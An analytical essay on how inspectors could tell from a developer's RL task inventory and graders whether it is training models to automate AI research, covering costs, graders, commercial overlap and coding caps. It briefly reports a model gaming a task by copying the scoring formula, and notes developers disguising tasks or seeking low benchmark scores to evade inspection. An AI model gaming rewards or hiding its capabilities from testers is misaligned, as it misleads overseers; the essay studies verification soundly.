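That took 1,024 GPUs running in parallel. They trained for 68 rounds, which would come to about 29,000 GPU-hours if every experiment ran for its full time. Writing 128 ideas would cost about $16, at the maximum length of 8,192 tokens each and the $15 per million tokens that Erdil and colleagues assumed. Testing them would cost about $850 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, more than 50 times as much. For the post-training task, each experiment needed only one GPU, but a group of 256 rollouts still needed 256 GPUs.

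The model learned little from all this computing. Its average reward on the pretraining task rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the original code, unchanged, would have earned about 0.307. The reward was one divided by the loss, and ideas that failed to run earned zero. The best idea in each round did not improve over time. By the end, 119 of the 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes, compared with 51 at the start. The model had learned to propose safe adjustments that would run without errors. The experiment used a model with 30 billion parameters and a standard training method, so a frontier developer might do much better. But it shows that a developer can use a lot of computing to train a model on research tasks without making it good at research.

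Grading by training a model also makes rollouts uneven in length, which can distort what the model learns. Suppose a model chooses a one-second program as often as a 100-second one. If the training system uses results as they arrive, it will collect about 100 times as many from the quick program. Yang and colleagues found that their model drifted towards quick, mediocre solutions for this reason. They corrected it by multiplying each update by the program's running time, which improved the best solutions by 3.85% on average.

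Their second problem was that a program that crashed while loading the data earned the same reward as one that was nearly right. So they used a separate, fixed copy of the original model to insert lines that printed messages such as "loaded data", and gave 0.1 points for each stage the program reached. The best solutions improved by 22%. Before these changes, the model had solved one task, picking out the phrase that conveyed a tweet's sentiment, without any machine learning. It copied the competition's scoring formula into its program and searched each tweet for the phrase that matched best. So even a task from a machine learning competition may not train machine learning skills.

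Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, took the opposite approach and penalized running time. They subtracted ρδ from each reward, where δ is the program's running time and ρ is an estimate of the reward that a good solution earns per second. This alone would have encouraged programs that crashed immediately, since they use almost no time, so the researchers counted every failure as taking the full time limit and added a further penalty. On a task about identifying authors, the model learned a simple method that ran in five seconds and beat a 13-second program from ordinary RL. They also applied the method to a pretraining task on eight GPUs. How long a rollout takes on a given task therefore depends partly on how the developer sets the reward.

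### Making such tasks cheaper

Developers have good reason to avoid these costs, and they have found ways to do so for machine learning engineering. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* describes SandMLE, a method from researchers at Meta that replaces large datasets with very small artificial ones. The original tasks averaged about four million examples each, and a typical program took 196 seconds to run. With 50 to 200 examples, it took 14 seconds, more than 13 times faster. For eight rollouts that each ran 20 programs, the total running time would fall from 8.7 hours to 38 minutes.

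SandMLE has AI agents design a new problem around a rule that they already know, because deleting most of a real dataset would make its test set and leaderboard invalid. For example, they might turn a task about classifying pictures of animals into one about road damage. One agent decides that the amount of edge detail in an image determines how severe the damage is, and that some blur will make this harder to detect. Another writes a program that draws the images, calculates the correct labels and tries several simple solutions to set the score thresholds. The researchers produced 848 training tasks from 60 original ones.

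The reward adds up points for progress:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.3 × valid entry + 0.1 × median + 0.2 × bronze + 0.2 × silver + 0.1 × gold

Format is the share of steps in which the model laid out its reasoning as instructed, and every other term is 1 if the model reached that level and 0 if it didn't. A correctly formatted attempt that earned bronze but not silver would score 0.7. Because lower levels also earn points, the model can learn from the difference between a poor entry and a fairly good one, even if neither wins gold.

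The gains on real Kaggle tasks look larger as percentages than as counts. The largest of three models doubled its medal rate on a test of 22 competitions, from 13.6% to 27.3%, by winning medals in six instead of three. The smallest went from three to five, and the middle one from four to five. When the largest model worked inside AIDE, a different program for organising its attempts, it won three medals both before and after training. SandMLE provides stronger evidence that this kind of RL can be done with few resources than that it produces models that are much better at engineering.

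Low-compute tasks like these are harder for an inspector to notice. A quarter of SandMLE's tasks are about healthcare, 18% are about retail and 14% are about manufacturing, and a typical program finishes in seconds. An inspector who looked only at subjects and running times could easily mistake the tasks for ordinary data analysis. The grader would still show that they are machine learning engineering, because it scores predictions on hidden data.

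Shrinking the data should work less well for AI research. A small artificial dataset can still teach a model how to build a sensible classifier. But pretraining research aims to find changes that help large models, and Si and colleagues warn that the best ideas from their small experiments may not work at a larger scale. A developer that wanted useful answers would still have to run some experiments large enough to trust.

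Research tasks have also become easier to write, even when running them still takes a lot of computing power. In ML-AutoResearch, Cai and colleagues' generator of machine learning research tasks, GPT-5 proposed 1,000 topics and a dataset for each. A search of Hugging Face, a website that hosts open datasets, found suitable data for most of them. Together with some topics that needed no data, this left 914. GPT-5 then wrote and tested starting code and a grader for each task. If something broke, it repaired the code or started again, and tasks that failed repeatedly were dropped. This left 555 tasks, and each attempt at a task used a GPU.

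These tasks passed if they ran to the end and produced a valid score, so no person checked whether they were worthwhile research. The topics ranged from methods for training models to represent sentences to spotting anomalies in tables. The first fits the definition of AI research, while the second looks more like machine learning engineering. An inspector would have to sort the tasks one by one rather than rely on the word "research" in the generator's name.

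Comparing the tasks with known benchmarks wouldn't help much either. None of the 555 tasks shared an eight-word sequence with those in two public test sets, MLGym and MLAgentBench, and only six were even moderately similar in meaning. Training on attempts at the generated tasks still improved results on both. On MLAgentBench, the largest model's average score rose from 0.13 to 0.42, though scores varied widely between runs. Cai and colleagues trained their models by imitation and describe RL on the same tasks as a natural next step.

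### One repository with two graders

Two tasks can differ only in the grader. Suppose both give a model the same tools and the same code for training a small language model. In one, training crashes whenever someone resumes it from a saved copy, and the model has to fix the fault so that the tests pass. This is software engineering, even though the code trains an AI. In the other, the model has to lower the small model's loss. This is AI research, because success would mean a better training method.

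*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) contains tasks of the second kind. A coding agent gets one of ten frozen research repositories and four hours on a GPU, and has to write a change that measurably improves the training algorithm. An inspector who saw only the files could mistake these tasks for ordinary repairs to machine learning software, which many companies would pay for.

To tell whether a task is research or software engineering, the inspector has to find out what the grader's test runs. The form of the result is not enough, because a developer can easily turn a numerical score into a pass-or-fail test, or the reverse. For example, a test could train the model and pass if the loss was below 3.28, the target in a popular contest to train a small language model quickly. The task would still be research, even though the grader returned only a 1 or a 0.

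AI agents can use ordinary software tests to improve themselves. *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes agents that edit their own code, run a set of tests, keep the version that passes more of them and repeat. Two such systems, the Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines, achieved the best open-source results on coding this way. The tests measure only programming ability, so to classify such a task correctly, an inspector also needs to know which program the model can edit.

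### Tasks sold as self-improvement

Searching an inventory for the words "recursive self-improvement" would flag too many environments. On a page titled *Environments for Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, an unnamed data supplier offers four sample environments. One is clearly AI research, since the model has to improve the mathematical reasoning of a small language model, using two GPUs and a larger model as a teacher. The other three are about predicting how proteins bind to small molecules, choosing the sizes of components on a chip, and deciding when a warehouse should reorder stock.

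The supplier uses the term for the way the model works in every environment. The model starts with a weak method, tries changes, and keeps only those that help. A sealed grader then runs the final method on data the model has never seen. The method improves itself only in the loose sense that each version builds on the last. A better rule for reordering stock, for example, would not improve the AI that found it.

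*RSI-Bench*, a test that includes versions of at least three of these samples, gives a better idea of the proportions. It lists 110 tasks in 15 fields, including railway dispatching, data protection law and the game 2048. Eight are about language model systems and training. Another five are about GPU kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on an accelerator. Faster kernels make AI models faster to train and run. That makes 13 clear cases of AI research, or 12% of the list. A few others are debatable, such as generating images in fewer steps.

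A developer that bought the whole collection would have some AI research tasks, but it might have wanted them mainly to train patience and careful experimentation, which are useful in many products. If a model learned those habits by scheduling trains, they could also help it with AI research, but that wouldn't make the railway task an AI research task.

### Predicting experiments instead of running them

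Tasks in which the model predicts an experiment's result are the hardest for an inspector who relies on hardware to detect. Wang and colleagues collected records of 2,653 past experiments on pretraining, post-training and running models efficiently. Each record describes the starting system, the change made to it and how much the change helped or hurt. The experiments used 171,862 H100 GPU-hours, or about 65 each, but checking a prediction against an existing record takes almost no computing.

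In one study, researchers gave Claude Opus 5 a description of an experiment and had it estimate the result, with and without records of other experiments in the prompt. They compared the model's ranking of the proposed changes with the true ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With records from the same research setting, average agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.77. With records only from other settings, it rose from 0.63 to 0.73 on a different set of tests. When the model had to pick three experiments out of 16, records from the same setting reduced the loss from missing the best one by 58%.

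Good predictions require more than remembering which changes usually help. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of an optimiser called Muon would improve a system named Nanochat, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. Nanochat was already using Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude predicted this correctly, even without any records.

Wang and colleagues did not train a model on the records, but they hope to. The RL task would be simple. The model would see a proposed change and predict the gain, and a closer prediction would earn a higher reward. The environment would need no accelerators, and a rollout might take a minute. Someone reviewing an inventory of environments would have to read the question itself to distinguish it from any other question with a numerical answer.

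This is a problem for inspectors because choosing experiments may be a more valuable skill than running them, and Field and colleagues' interviewees often expected it to be harder for AI systems. If so, a developer might train the scarcer research skill with the tasks that need the least hardware. The developer would still need a large collection of past results, which favours companies that have run many experiments. Records of familiar changes also might not teach a model to judge a new idea.

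### Which marks an inspector can trust

The content of a task is the most reliable sign that it is AI research, provided the inspector looks at what the model is improving and ignores the label. This test distinguishes repairing a training program from searching for a better training method, and the warehouse task from the language model task. It also identifies the prediction task, which a test based on hardware would miss. Some cases will remain open to dispute, so an agreement would have to specify, for example, whether making GPU kernels faster counts as AI research. Developers could also disguise the content to some extent, since SandMLE's agents already move problems from one subject to another automatically, but a task whose code has to train a language model would be harder to disguise.

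Graders are almost as informative, but only if the inspector can read or run them. A grader that trains a language model and measures its loss is strong evidence of AI research, regardless of the instructions. A report that the grader "runs tests" or "returns a score" is nearly useless, since a developer can switch from one to the other with a line of code.

Accelerators inside the environment are still a useful warning sign, especially when each attempt uses eight or 16 of them. A single GPU is much weaker evidence, because Kaggle tasks and the protein task can use one too. The model also may not need the accelerator it is given. In a Vals AI task, agents have an H100 to help them compress Wikipedia text, but the leading entries mostly used methods other than neural networks. The absence of accelerators is becoming less reassuring, since a model can practise improving an automated judge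 or predicting the results of experiments without any in the environment.

Duration is the weakest sign that a task is AI research. SandMLE cut running times by a factor of more than 13. Running times also depend on the training method. Yang and colleagues gave more weight to updates from slower programs, while Tian and Yang included a time penalty in the reward. Long tasks aren't necessarily research. In *RSI-Bench*, for example, agents can spend hours rebuilding a database server in another programming language.

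The second premise therefore holds fairly well if an inspector can open the tasks and their graders, but poorly if the inspector has only names, running times and hardware records. An inspector with only those records would catch a developer that trained on large pretraining experiments, but could miss one that had moved to small datasets and past results. The inspector might also wrongly accuse a company that wanted better warehouse software of targeting AI research.

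## How far commercial coding and agent products need the same training

An inspector who finds AI research tasks among a developer's tasks still has to ask whether a purely commercial company would have the same ones. The argument's third premise is that it would not, because products such as coding agents don't need them. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on this premise. In the earlier example, finding research tasks was strong evidence if 5% of commercial developers had them, and weak evidence if 60% did.

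### Distinguishability and integration

Arms-control negotiators have long dealt with technologies that have both military and civilian uses. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed describing such technologies by two properties, which *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) later applied to AI. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a restricted use from a permitted one. Integration is how widely and deeply military and civilian organisations use the technology. Technologies with low distinguishability and high integration are the hardest to monitor, because inspectors have to look closely to tell the uses apart, and a close look exposes many secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

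*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates the two properties with missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and resemble few other structures. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may use valuable processes unrelated to any of these products.

Hickey expected AI training data to be hard to classify, because the same data can serve civilian and military purposes, and thought monitoring computing power was more promising. RL tasks are more specific than most data, and an inspector who can read the graders can usually pick out the AI research tasks. But a task that a research project and a commercial product would both use still has low distinguishability, because identifying it doesn't show what the developer is using it for.

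RL tasks as a group are also highly integrated with the civilian economy. An inspector searching a developer's task inventory for AI research tasks would also learn which industries the developer planned to enter next. But some kinds of task have far more commercial uses than others, so it makes sense to consider each kind separately.

### What customers pay for

Demand for coding tools is enough to explain why developers train models on repairing software repositories. Kourabi and Patel rank coding environments as the most sought after. The tasks have also become more like an engineer's daily work. One founder told Barber and Denain about environments that include GitHub, a code editor and Linear, a program for tracking bugs and requests. Cursor, which sells a code editor, can build training tasks from its own users' data. A company with no interest in AI research would want all of this,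 so an inspector who finds it has almost no evidence that the developer is targeting AI research capabilities.

Environments that involve long stretches of command-line work look more suspicious, but they have commercial uses too. Researchers run experiments by starting a job, watching the logs, fixing whatever breaks and starting again, and companies keep their websites running in much the same way. Fortune (2026) reports that the start-up Deeptune raised $43 million to simulate the daily work of several occupations, including DevOps engineers, who deploy software and keep it working. Kourabi and Patel describe environments that combine a browser, a code editor and the messaging program Slack, so that a simulated colleague can ask for a change when the model is halfway through a task. An agent that can look after a failing database overnight could probably look after a failing training run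 too, but demand from companies with databases is enough reason to train one.

Office work is one of the fastest-growing areas. A founder expected that "enterprise workflows are going to explode this year", because developers favour work that is both valuable and easy to measure. These workflows include filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. Plato, another start-up, builds simulated jobs for AI agents, and its backers include the head of Microsoft's AI division (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). GDPval, OpenAI's test of useful work, has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations.

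Few of these tasks teach anything specific to AI research, but they affect the share of training that goes to research tasks. A developer that adds a large office programme lowers that share even if it does just as much research training as before. An inspector therefore needs to know the absolute amount as well as the share. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. If only 5% of such a budget went on research tasks, that would still be $50 million, which is probably more than many smaller developers spend on tasks of every kind.

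Data science is closer to AI research. Retailers forecast demand and banks look for fraud with the same methods that win Kaggle competitions, so a company could sell an agent that builds predictive models. *Avalon-M1* reproduces a message board from a data science task, where several copies of the model post the scores of their predictive models, keep a leaderboard and share useful input features, much as a company's analytics team might.

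Such tasks reveal little about a developer's intent. The clearest example is *Frontis-MA1*, which describes training towards recursive self-improvement in machine learning engineering, with tasks drawn partly from filtered Kaggle competitions. A company selling a data science agent could use the same tasks, and an inspector who saw the competitions without the paper's title would have little reason to think the aim was self-improvement.

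### Suppliers and customers for machine learning work

Developers can also buy tasks plainly about AI. Preference Model, a start-up, makes Karotte, an open-source framework for building RL environments that resist reward hacking. It announced $16 million of funding in October 2026, according to Simplify's *Preference Model*. In its job advertisement *Machine Learning Engineer, RL Environments* (2026), the company describes itself as "building automated ML research engineering" and as a partner of leading AI labs. The engineer it hires would build environments for "ML research and engineering tasks", with the goal of automating machine learning.

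This advertisement shows what the company wants to sell, but it names no customers and gives no quantities, so it is poor evidence of how much the company sells. It also supports two different conclusions. Leading labs may buy machine learning tasks because their products need them, which would weaken the third premise. Or they may buy them to automate research, in which case an inspector should look for these purchases.

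Some of these tasks plausibly have a commercial use, because many companies want a model adapted to their own work. Prime Intellect runs training projects with customers, and AI Engineer's account of a talk by the company's applied research lead describes the goal as a model that keeps improving as it is used for real work. TrustList's *Trajectory raises $45M Series A for a self-serve post-training platform* reports that investors valued Trajectory, which offers similar training, at $300 million. An agent that can prepare data, choose settings and run the training would be very useful to customers who want to do this without specialists. Vals AI's test in which an agent has to make a model better at finance is close to a job that a bank might pay for.

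A fine-tuning company only needs an agent that can adapt a model with known methods, but the same grader can also reward an agent that finds better ones, so the inspector can't rule out the commercial explanation. Investment in fine-tuning platforms shows that people expect demand for adapted models, but it doesn't show that the platforms train agents to do the adapting.

One company, Mirendil, goes further and sells the research ability itself. Its investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) writes that Mirendil trains models that are expert at AI research and development and builds a product around them. The product is meant to work through research and engineering problems with less and less human intervention, and to let ordinary engineers do advanced AI work. As an investor, a16z has an incentive to make this sound close. But for a company like Mirendil, training on research tasks is ordinary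 product training, so an agreement that accepted commercial use as a justification would have to allow it.

### Faster code for accelerators

Tasks about GPU kernels have perhaps the best commercial excuse of any that also help AI research. A developer runs the same small programs billions of times to answer its users, so a modest improvement saves a lot of money. If a kernel takes up a fraction f of the time that chips spend serving a model, and a new version runs s times as fast, the new total time as a fraction of the old is

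(1 − f) + f / s

With f = 0.4 and s = 1.2, this comes to 0.933, so a developer that spent $1 billion a year on serving would save about $67 million. Chip makers and cloud companies would pay for the same skill. In another job advertisement, Preference Model looks for someone to build kernel environments that exercise real hardware features, and mentions new accelerators and reprogrammable chips as possible subjects.

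But the same improvements can also speed up training, which lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. An inspector could check which calculation a task involves. Serving and training a model both use the forward pass, which turns an input into an output, but only training uses the backward pass, which works out how to change each weight. A desire to cut serving costs would not easily explain a large collection of tasks about the backward pass, though a business fine-tuning models for customers could.

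### Tasks with few customers

Some AI research tasks have almost no outside buyers. Customers of a coding agent have no use for a model that has practised on OpenAI's or DeepSeek's private pretraining code, and very few of them pretrain large models at all. The same is true of most tasks on a developer's own RL algorithms, although a company that sells RL training could argue that better algorithms improve its service. Tasks that ask a model to predict the results of the developer's unpublished experiments are even harder to sell, because the model learns which ideas work in that developer's systems, and the developer would want to keep that secret.

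A developer accused on the basis of such tasks can reasonably reply that every company automates its own engineering. An AI company wants an agent that knows its training software, just as a bank wants one that knows its payment software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on the Chinese developer's later model, gives an example. The company collected about 200 tasks from the work of more than 50 of its own engineers. They included new features, bug fixes and diagnosis, and some used PyTorch, a standard library for training models, or CUDA, a system for programming GPUs. After quality checks, the company kept 30 tasks, of which the strongest version of the model solved 67%.

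DeepSeek used those 30 tasks to test the model, and 30 would be far too few for training. But a company that can turn its engineers' daily work into tests can turn more of it into training tasks. DeepSeek also has a motive to do so, because its own staff use the model for coding. It surveyed 85 developers and researchers who did, and 52% said the model was ready to be their main coding model, while another 39% leaned that way.

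The savings could justify the cost of the training. If a developer had 1,000 engineers who each cost $500,000 a year, making them 10% more productive would be worth $50 million a year. Mechanize estimates that computing costs $2,400 per task over several training runs, so training on 20,000 demanding tasks would cost $48 million. A developer might therefore train on its own code simply because its engineers are expensive.

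How well this reply works depends on the grader. It works well when the model repairs the developer's training program and the grader runs ordinary tests, since any company with a large codebase might want the same. It works less well when the grader rewards a lower loss, because the model is then practising finding better training methods. The earlier example gave all tasks on the developer's own pretraining code a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that 60% of developers targeting automated research have repair tasks on that code, compared with 35% of other developers, and that 45% and 5% respectively have tasks that reward a lower loss. Starting from 20%, finding repair tasks would raise the inspector's probability only to 30%, while finding tasks that reward a lower loss would raise it to 69%.

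Even a task that rewards better training methods could have a commercial motive, because an AI developer's product is the model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a new form of attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. Ordinarily the model compares a token with every token before it. In the new design, a small component that needs little computation scans the earlier tokens and selects 2,048, and the model runs the more demanding comparison only on those. For the last token of a 128,000-token document, that is about 1.6% of the earlier tokens. DeepSeek reports much lower serving costs for long inputs.

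Inventing this method was AI research, and it also made the product cheaper. A company might therefore train a model to find such methods only to cut its running costs. The third premise's claim that customers don't need research tasks is still fairly plausible, but a company selling coding agents might train on those tasks anyway.

This reply helps a developer defend its intentions more than it reassures a rival worried about the result. A model trained to improve pretraining methods has learned to do so even if the developer only wanted to save money. An innocent motive would not help the developer under an agreement that restricted the ability itself. If the agreement restricted only research done without people, the inspector would again have to ask how the company planned to use the model.

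### Reading DeepSeek's task list

*DeepSeek-V3.2* also includes a short list of the agent tasks in its RL training, divided into four groups, so the inference can be tried on a real developer.

| Kind of task | Number | Share | How DeepSeek made the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | 59% | AI agents explored obscure subjects online and wrote questions about them |
| Code repair | 24,667 | 29% | A program paired reported problems with their fixes on GitHub |
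| Code interpreter | 5,908 | 7% | DeepSeek gathered maths, logic and data science problems that call for running code |
| General | 4,417 | 5% | An AI agent invented tasks, such as planning a trip, and the tools to solve them |

DeepSeek's training methods look like those of a company that wants to sell a search assistant and a coding agent, and they don't suggest an interest in automating AI research. For the search tasks, DeepSeek kept only questions whose answer it could verify and for which every trial answer was wrong. For code repair, it checked each human fix with the usual software tests. In one of the general tasks, the model plans a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a hotel or restaurant, with a meal budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel.

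But an inspector shouldn't clear DeepSeek based on the table alone. The report does not list the repositories behind the coding tasks, and GitHub hosts PyTorch and many other tools for training models alongside ordinary business software. Fixing a bug in PyTorch would still count as software engineering, but an inspector should be more interested in 5,000 such fixes than in 50. The data science problems in the code interpreter group could also include some machine learning engineering.

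The table also covers only part of the training. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and logical reasoning, each with a large amount of RL, and then used them to produce training data for the final model. The table has no counts for reasoning tasks without tools, and someone who inspected only the last RL run would miss much of what the final model had learned from. DeepSeek says its post-training budget was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, but doesn't say how much went to each of the four groups, so a group with few tasks could have used much of the computing.

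An inspector also couldn't have learned from the table that DeepSeek was interested in its own engineering. That interest, which may have been entirely ordinary, became public about six months later with the tests built from its engineers' work. An inventory written for readers of a technical report can be accurate and still omit what an inspector most wants to know.

A longer list can have the same weakness. *Avalon-M1* sorts its 147 environments by industry, with groups such as financial services, healthcare, and software and IT, but none for AI research. Its developers did build machine learning environments, so these must be in one or more of the other groups. Sorting by the customer's industry helps a company explain how broadly useful its model is, but an inspector would need the environments sorted by what each task improves.

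### When a developer announces the aim

Several leading developers are largely open about aiming to automate AI research. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, and that Anthropic expected that in 2027 systems like Claude would be able to make breakthroughs on their own that would otherwise take years. They add that all the labs are pursuing automated AI research. Scher likewise writes that frontier companies are working to automate the labour of their engineers and researchers.

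Once a developer has said this, its task inventory adds little evidence about its aim. Using the earlier ratio of 6, an inspector who was already 95% sure would move only to 99% after finding tasks on the developer's own pretraining code. Finding none would lower the figure only to 89%, because the inspector would think it more likely that the tasks were somewhere else than that the developer had not meant what it said.

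Open declarations also make it harder to test the third premise. Estimating how often purely commercial developers have research tasks requires looking at developers that aren't trying to automate research. If every frontier lab is trying to, finding such tasks at all of them doesn't show what a coding product needs. Companies that sell coding tools and have no such ambition would be the natural comparison, but they tend to be smaller and might leave out research tasks because they can't afford the accelerators. The 5% and 60% in the earlier example are therefore hard to replace with real numbers.

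An inventory of training environments could still show how seriously a developer is pursuing a declared aim. Ambitious targets attract investors and staff, so a company might announce plans for an automated researcher but spend very little on training one. Another might move within a year from tasks about tuning a small model to tasks that cover whole research projects. The amount of computing used for each kind of task would help a rival government tell which was happening.

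Inferring a developer's aims from its training tasks matters more when the developer has denied the aim or said nothing, as with a secret government project or a company that has promised to stop. In those cases the inspector can't rely on public statements, and tasks with few commercial uses would be significant evidence.

### What a cap on coding would do

Because commercial and research training overlap, government rules meant to restrict research training can also restrict commercial training. Scher discusses an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, under which countries would prevent the creation of models able to automate prohibited research. The agreement might, for example, limit coding tokens to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set threshold on AI research benchmarks. Inspectors would identify the training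 data, classify it as code or not, and test the model.

Such a cap would seriously harm coding products if it applied to RL tasks. DeepSeek's inventory has 24,667 code repair tasks and 60,600 other agent tasks. For code repair to make up 5% of the total, the company would have to cut it to about 3,190 tasks, a reduction of 87%. If the rule also counted code interpreter tasks as coding, DeepSeek could keep about 2,880 of the 30,575 tasks in the two groups. The cap would be just as severe in midtraining, where software repositories and code changes made up about 61% of the mixture for two of NVIDIA's models.

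Scher's proposal is part of an agreement that would stop frontier development anyway, so some of this damage is intended. Companies could keep serving their existing models, but coding assistants would gradually fall behind as programming languages and libraries changed, because replacements trained under the cap would probably be worse at coding. A government that wanted only to slow automated research would give up improvements to one of AI's most valuable products, including for hospitals and retailers that have never trained a language model.

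The ceiling on benchmark scores targets the dangerous ability more directly. It would still catch some coding products, because AI research benchmarks involve a great deal of programming. It is also better at establishing a violation than at ruling one out, because a high score shows that a model can do the tasks, while a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out what it can do. The developer would also have good reason to want a low score. Scher suggests fine-tuning the model during the test to reveal more of its ability, but acknowledges that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

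### Why a share of data fits RL badly

In pretraining, a share of data has a fairly clear meaning, because the developer has a fixed collection of text and an inspector can count the tokens of code in it before training begins. In RL, the developer supplies tasks, and during training the model writes most of the text it learns from. A bug report of 500 tokens might lead to 64 attempts of 50,000 tokens each, or 3.2 million tokens in total. An inspector who counted tokens before training would count only the bug report, because the attempts wouldn't exist yet.

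It is also unclear which of those tokens are code. In a typical repair, the model reasons in English, runs commands, reads files and test results, and changes a few lines. By a strict count, code might be a small part of a rollout whose whole purpose was programming. Conversely, an agent may write a program to tidy a spreadsheet or solve a maths problem, as DeepSeek's code interpreter tasks encourage it to do. It is a further question whether to count files and test results, because the environment produced them and training usually adjusts the model only for tokens that the model wrote itself.

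Counting tasks can give a very different answer from counting environments. *Avalon-M1*'s software and IT group contains 4.2% of its tasks (91,483 of 2.2 million), which would satisfy a 5% cap, but 33% of its environments (48 of 147). The training program chooses an environment first and then a task within it, so the share of tasks greatly understates how often the model practises software work. Science and education has the opposite imbalance, with 85% of the tasks and 15% of the environments.

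Even the share of environments is only a rough guide, because the mixture changes during the run. *Avalon-M1*'s training program favours environments in which the model's performance is changing quickly, and switches to others as progress levels off. Its developers also added some environments partway through. A developer using this method couldn't promise to keep coding below 5% without imposing a limit. The program would then have to stop choosing coding tasks when it reached the limit, even if the model was learning most from them.

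If an agreement avoided these problems by adding up all the tokens from every stage, the cap would become easy to satisfy. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens, of which 3% are code, and then has it write 200 billion tokens in RL, all of which count as code. The total share is

(0.3 trillion + 0.2 trillion) / (10 trillion + 0.2 trillion) = 4.9%

The developer could devote its entire RL run to programming, or to AI research, and still comply. It could also add ordinary text so that it could train on more code. A cap for each stage would prevent this, but it would again harm coding products and bring back all the difficulties of counting.

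A narrower rule would limit how much computing developers use for training on AI research tasks, such as those whose graders reward better training methods. It would leave code repair and office work almost entirely unaffected, but it would hurt companies like Mirendil, and developers would dispute whether work on kernels and fine-tuning counts as AI research. Inspectors would have to read graders instead of counting tokens. The rule would work only if research ability depended on training on AI research tasks, so that a developer that trained only on ordinary programming couldn't reach it.

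## Whether research ability depends on training on research tasks

The argument's fourth premise is that the ability to do AI research depends on training on AI research tasks. If training on bug fixes and office work can also produce that ability, an inventory without research tasks proves little.

The word "depends" can mean three things here. Research tasks are necessary if a developer can't produce research ability without them, however much other training it does. They are efficient if they produce more research ability per dollar than ordinary coding tasks do. They are sufficient if training on enough of them would produce a model that can do research without people.

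The fourth premise is that training on research tasks is necessary for research ability. If it were only more efficient than the alternatives, an inspector who found no research tasks could still be somewhat reassured, because a developer in a hurry would normally choose it. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is targeting automated research, and that 90% of developers with that goal would use research tasks, compared with 10% of other developers. Finding none would lower the inspector's estimate to 3%. If half of the developers in that 90% could switch to ordinary coding tasks to avoid detection, finding none would lower it only to 13%. Whether research tasks are sufficient matters instead for how alarmed a rival should be after finding them.

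### What ordinary coding practice teaches

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) tested how widely the benefits of training on coding tasks extend to other tasks. They work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks. They used RL to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of these, the model had to make a specified change to a real software repository. In the other 700, it had to produce a specific result in a command-line environment, and hidden checks tested the environment's final state.

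The reward gave partial credit, but only if the model broke nothing:

R = G × (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n

G is 1 if every test of the software's existing behaviour still passes and 0 otherwise. Each F is the score, from 0 to 1, on one check of the requested behaviour. An attempt that satisfies three of 12 checks without breaking any existing feature earns 0.25, while one that satisfies all 12 but breaks an existing feature earns 0. The command-line tasks had no existing behaviour to test, so G was always 1. As in SandMLE, partial credit lets the model learn even when every attempt at a task fails, as long as some attempts come closer than others.

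The training was small by the standards of a leading developer. It took 108 rounds, each with 16 tasks and eight attempts per task, or 13,824 attempts. Erdil and colleagues' assumptions imply a cost of $7.50 per attempt at a demanding task, so the training would cost about $104,000. The model improved on all six benchmarks the researchers tried.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
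|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix problems in 11 repositories | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | Add new features to 91 repositories | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Solve hard command-line tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Solve longer tasks in seven fields, including machine learning | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Solve a corrected version of the same set | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
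| SWE-Marathon | Build complete systems over several hours | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the six intervals include zero, so each of those gains, taken alone, could be due to chance. The average gain across the five independent sets of tasks is 7 points, with an interval of 3 to 11, which is hard to attribute to chance. The most interesting result for an inspector is on SWE-Marathon, where the model went from solving one of 20 tasks to solving five. These tasks, which experts estimated would take a person up to 400 hours, were longer than any in the training. The model also used a different harness there, the program that gives it tools and passes its commands to the computer.

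Mehta and colleagues compared the original and trained models' attempts at the same tasks to find out what had changed. One task was to write a solver for a two-dimensional physics problem without any reference answers. The original model wrongly treated the problem as one-dimensional and tested its solver on data based on the same mistake, so the test could not reveal the error. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution that it could write down exactly, worked out the input that would produce it, and used the pair to check its solver independently. In another task, the trained model had to write a decompression program without any compressed files for testing, so it wrote a compressor first.

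The researchers conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" more than new subject knowledge. The habits it learned would also be useful in AI research, where an experiment built on a mistaken assumption can produce misleading results. However, the comparison focused on tasks that only the trained model had solved, which would tend to make the new habits look more consistent than they are.

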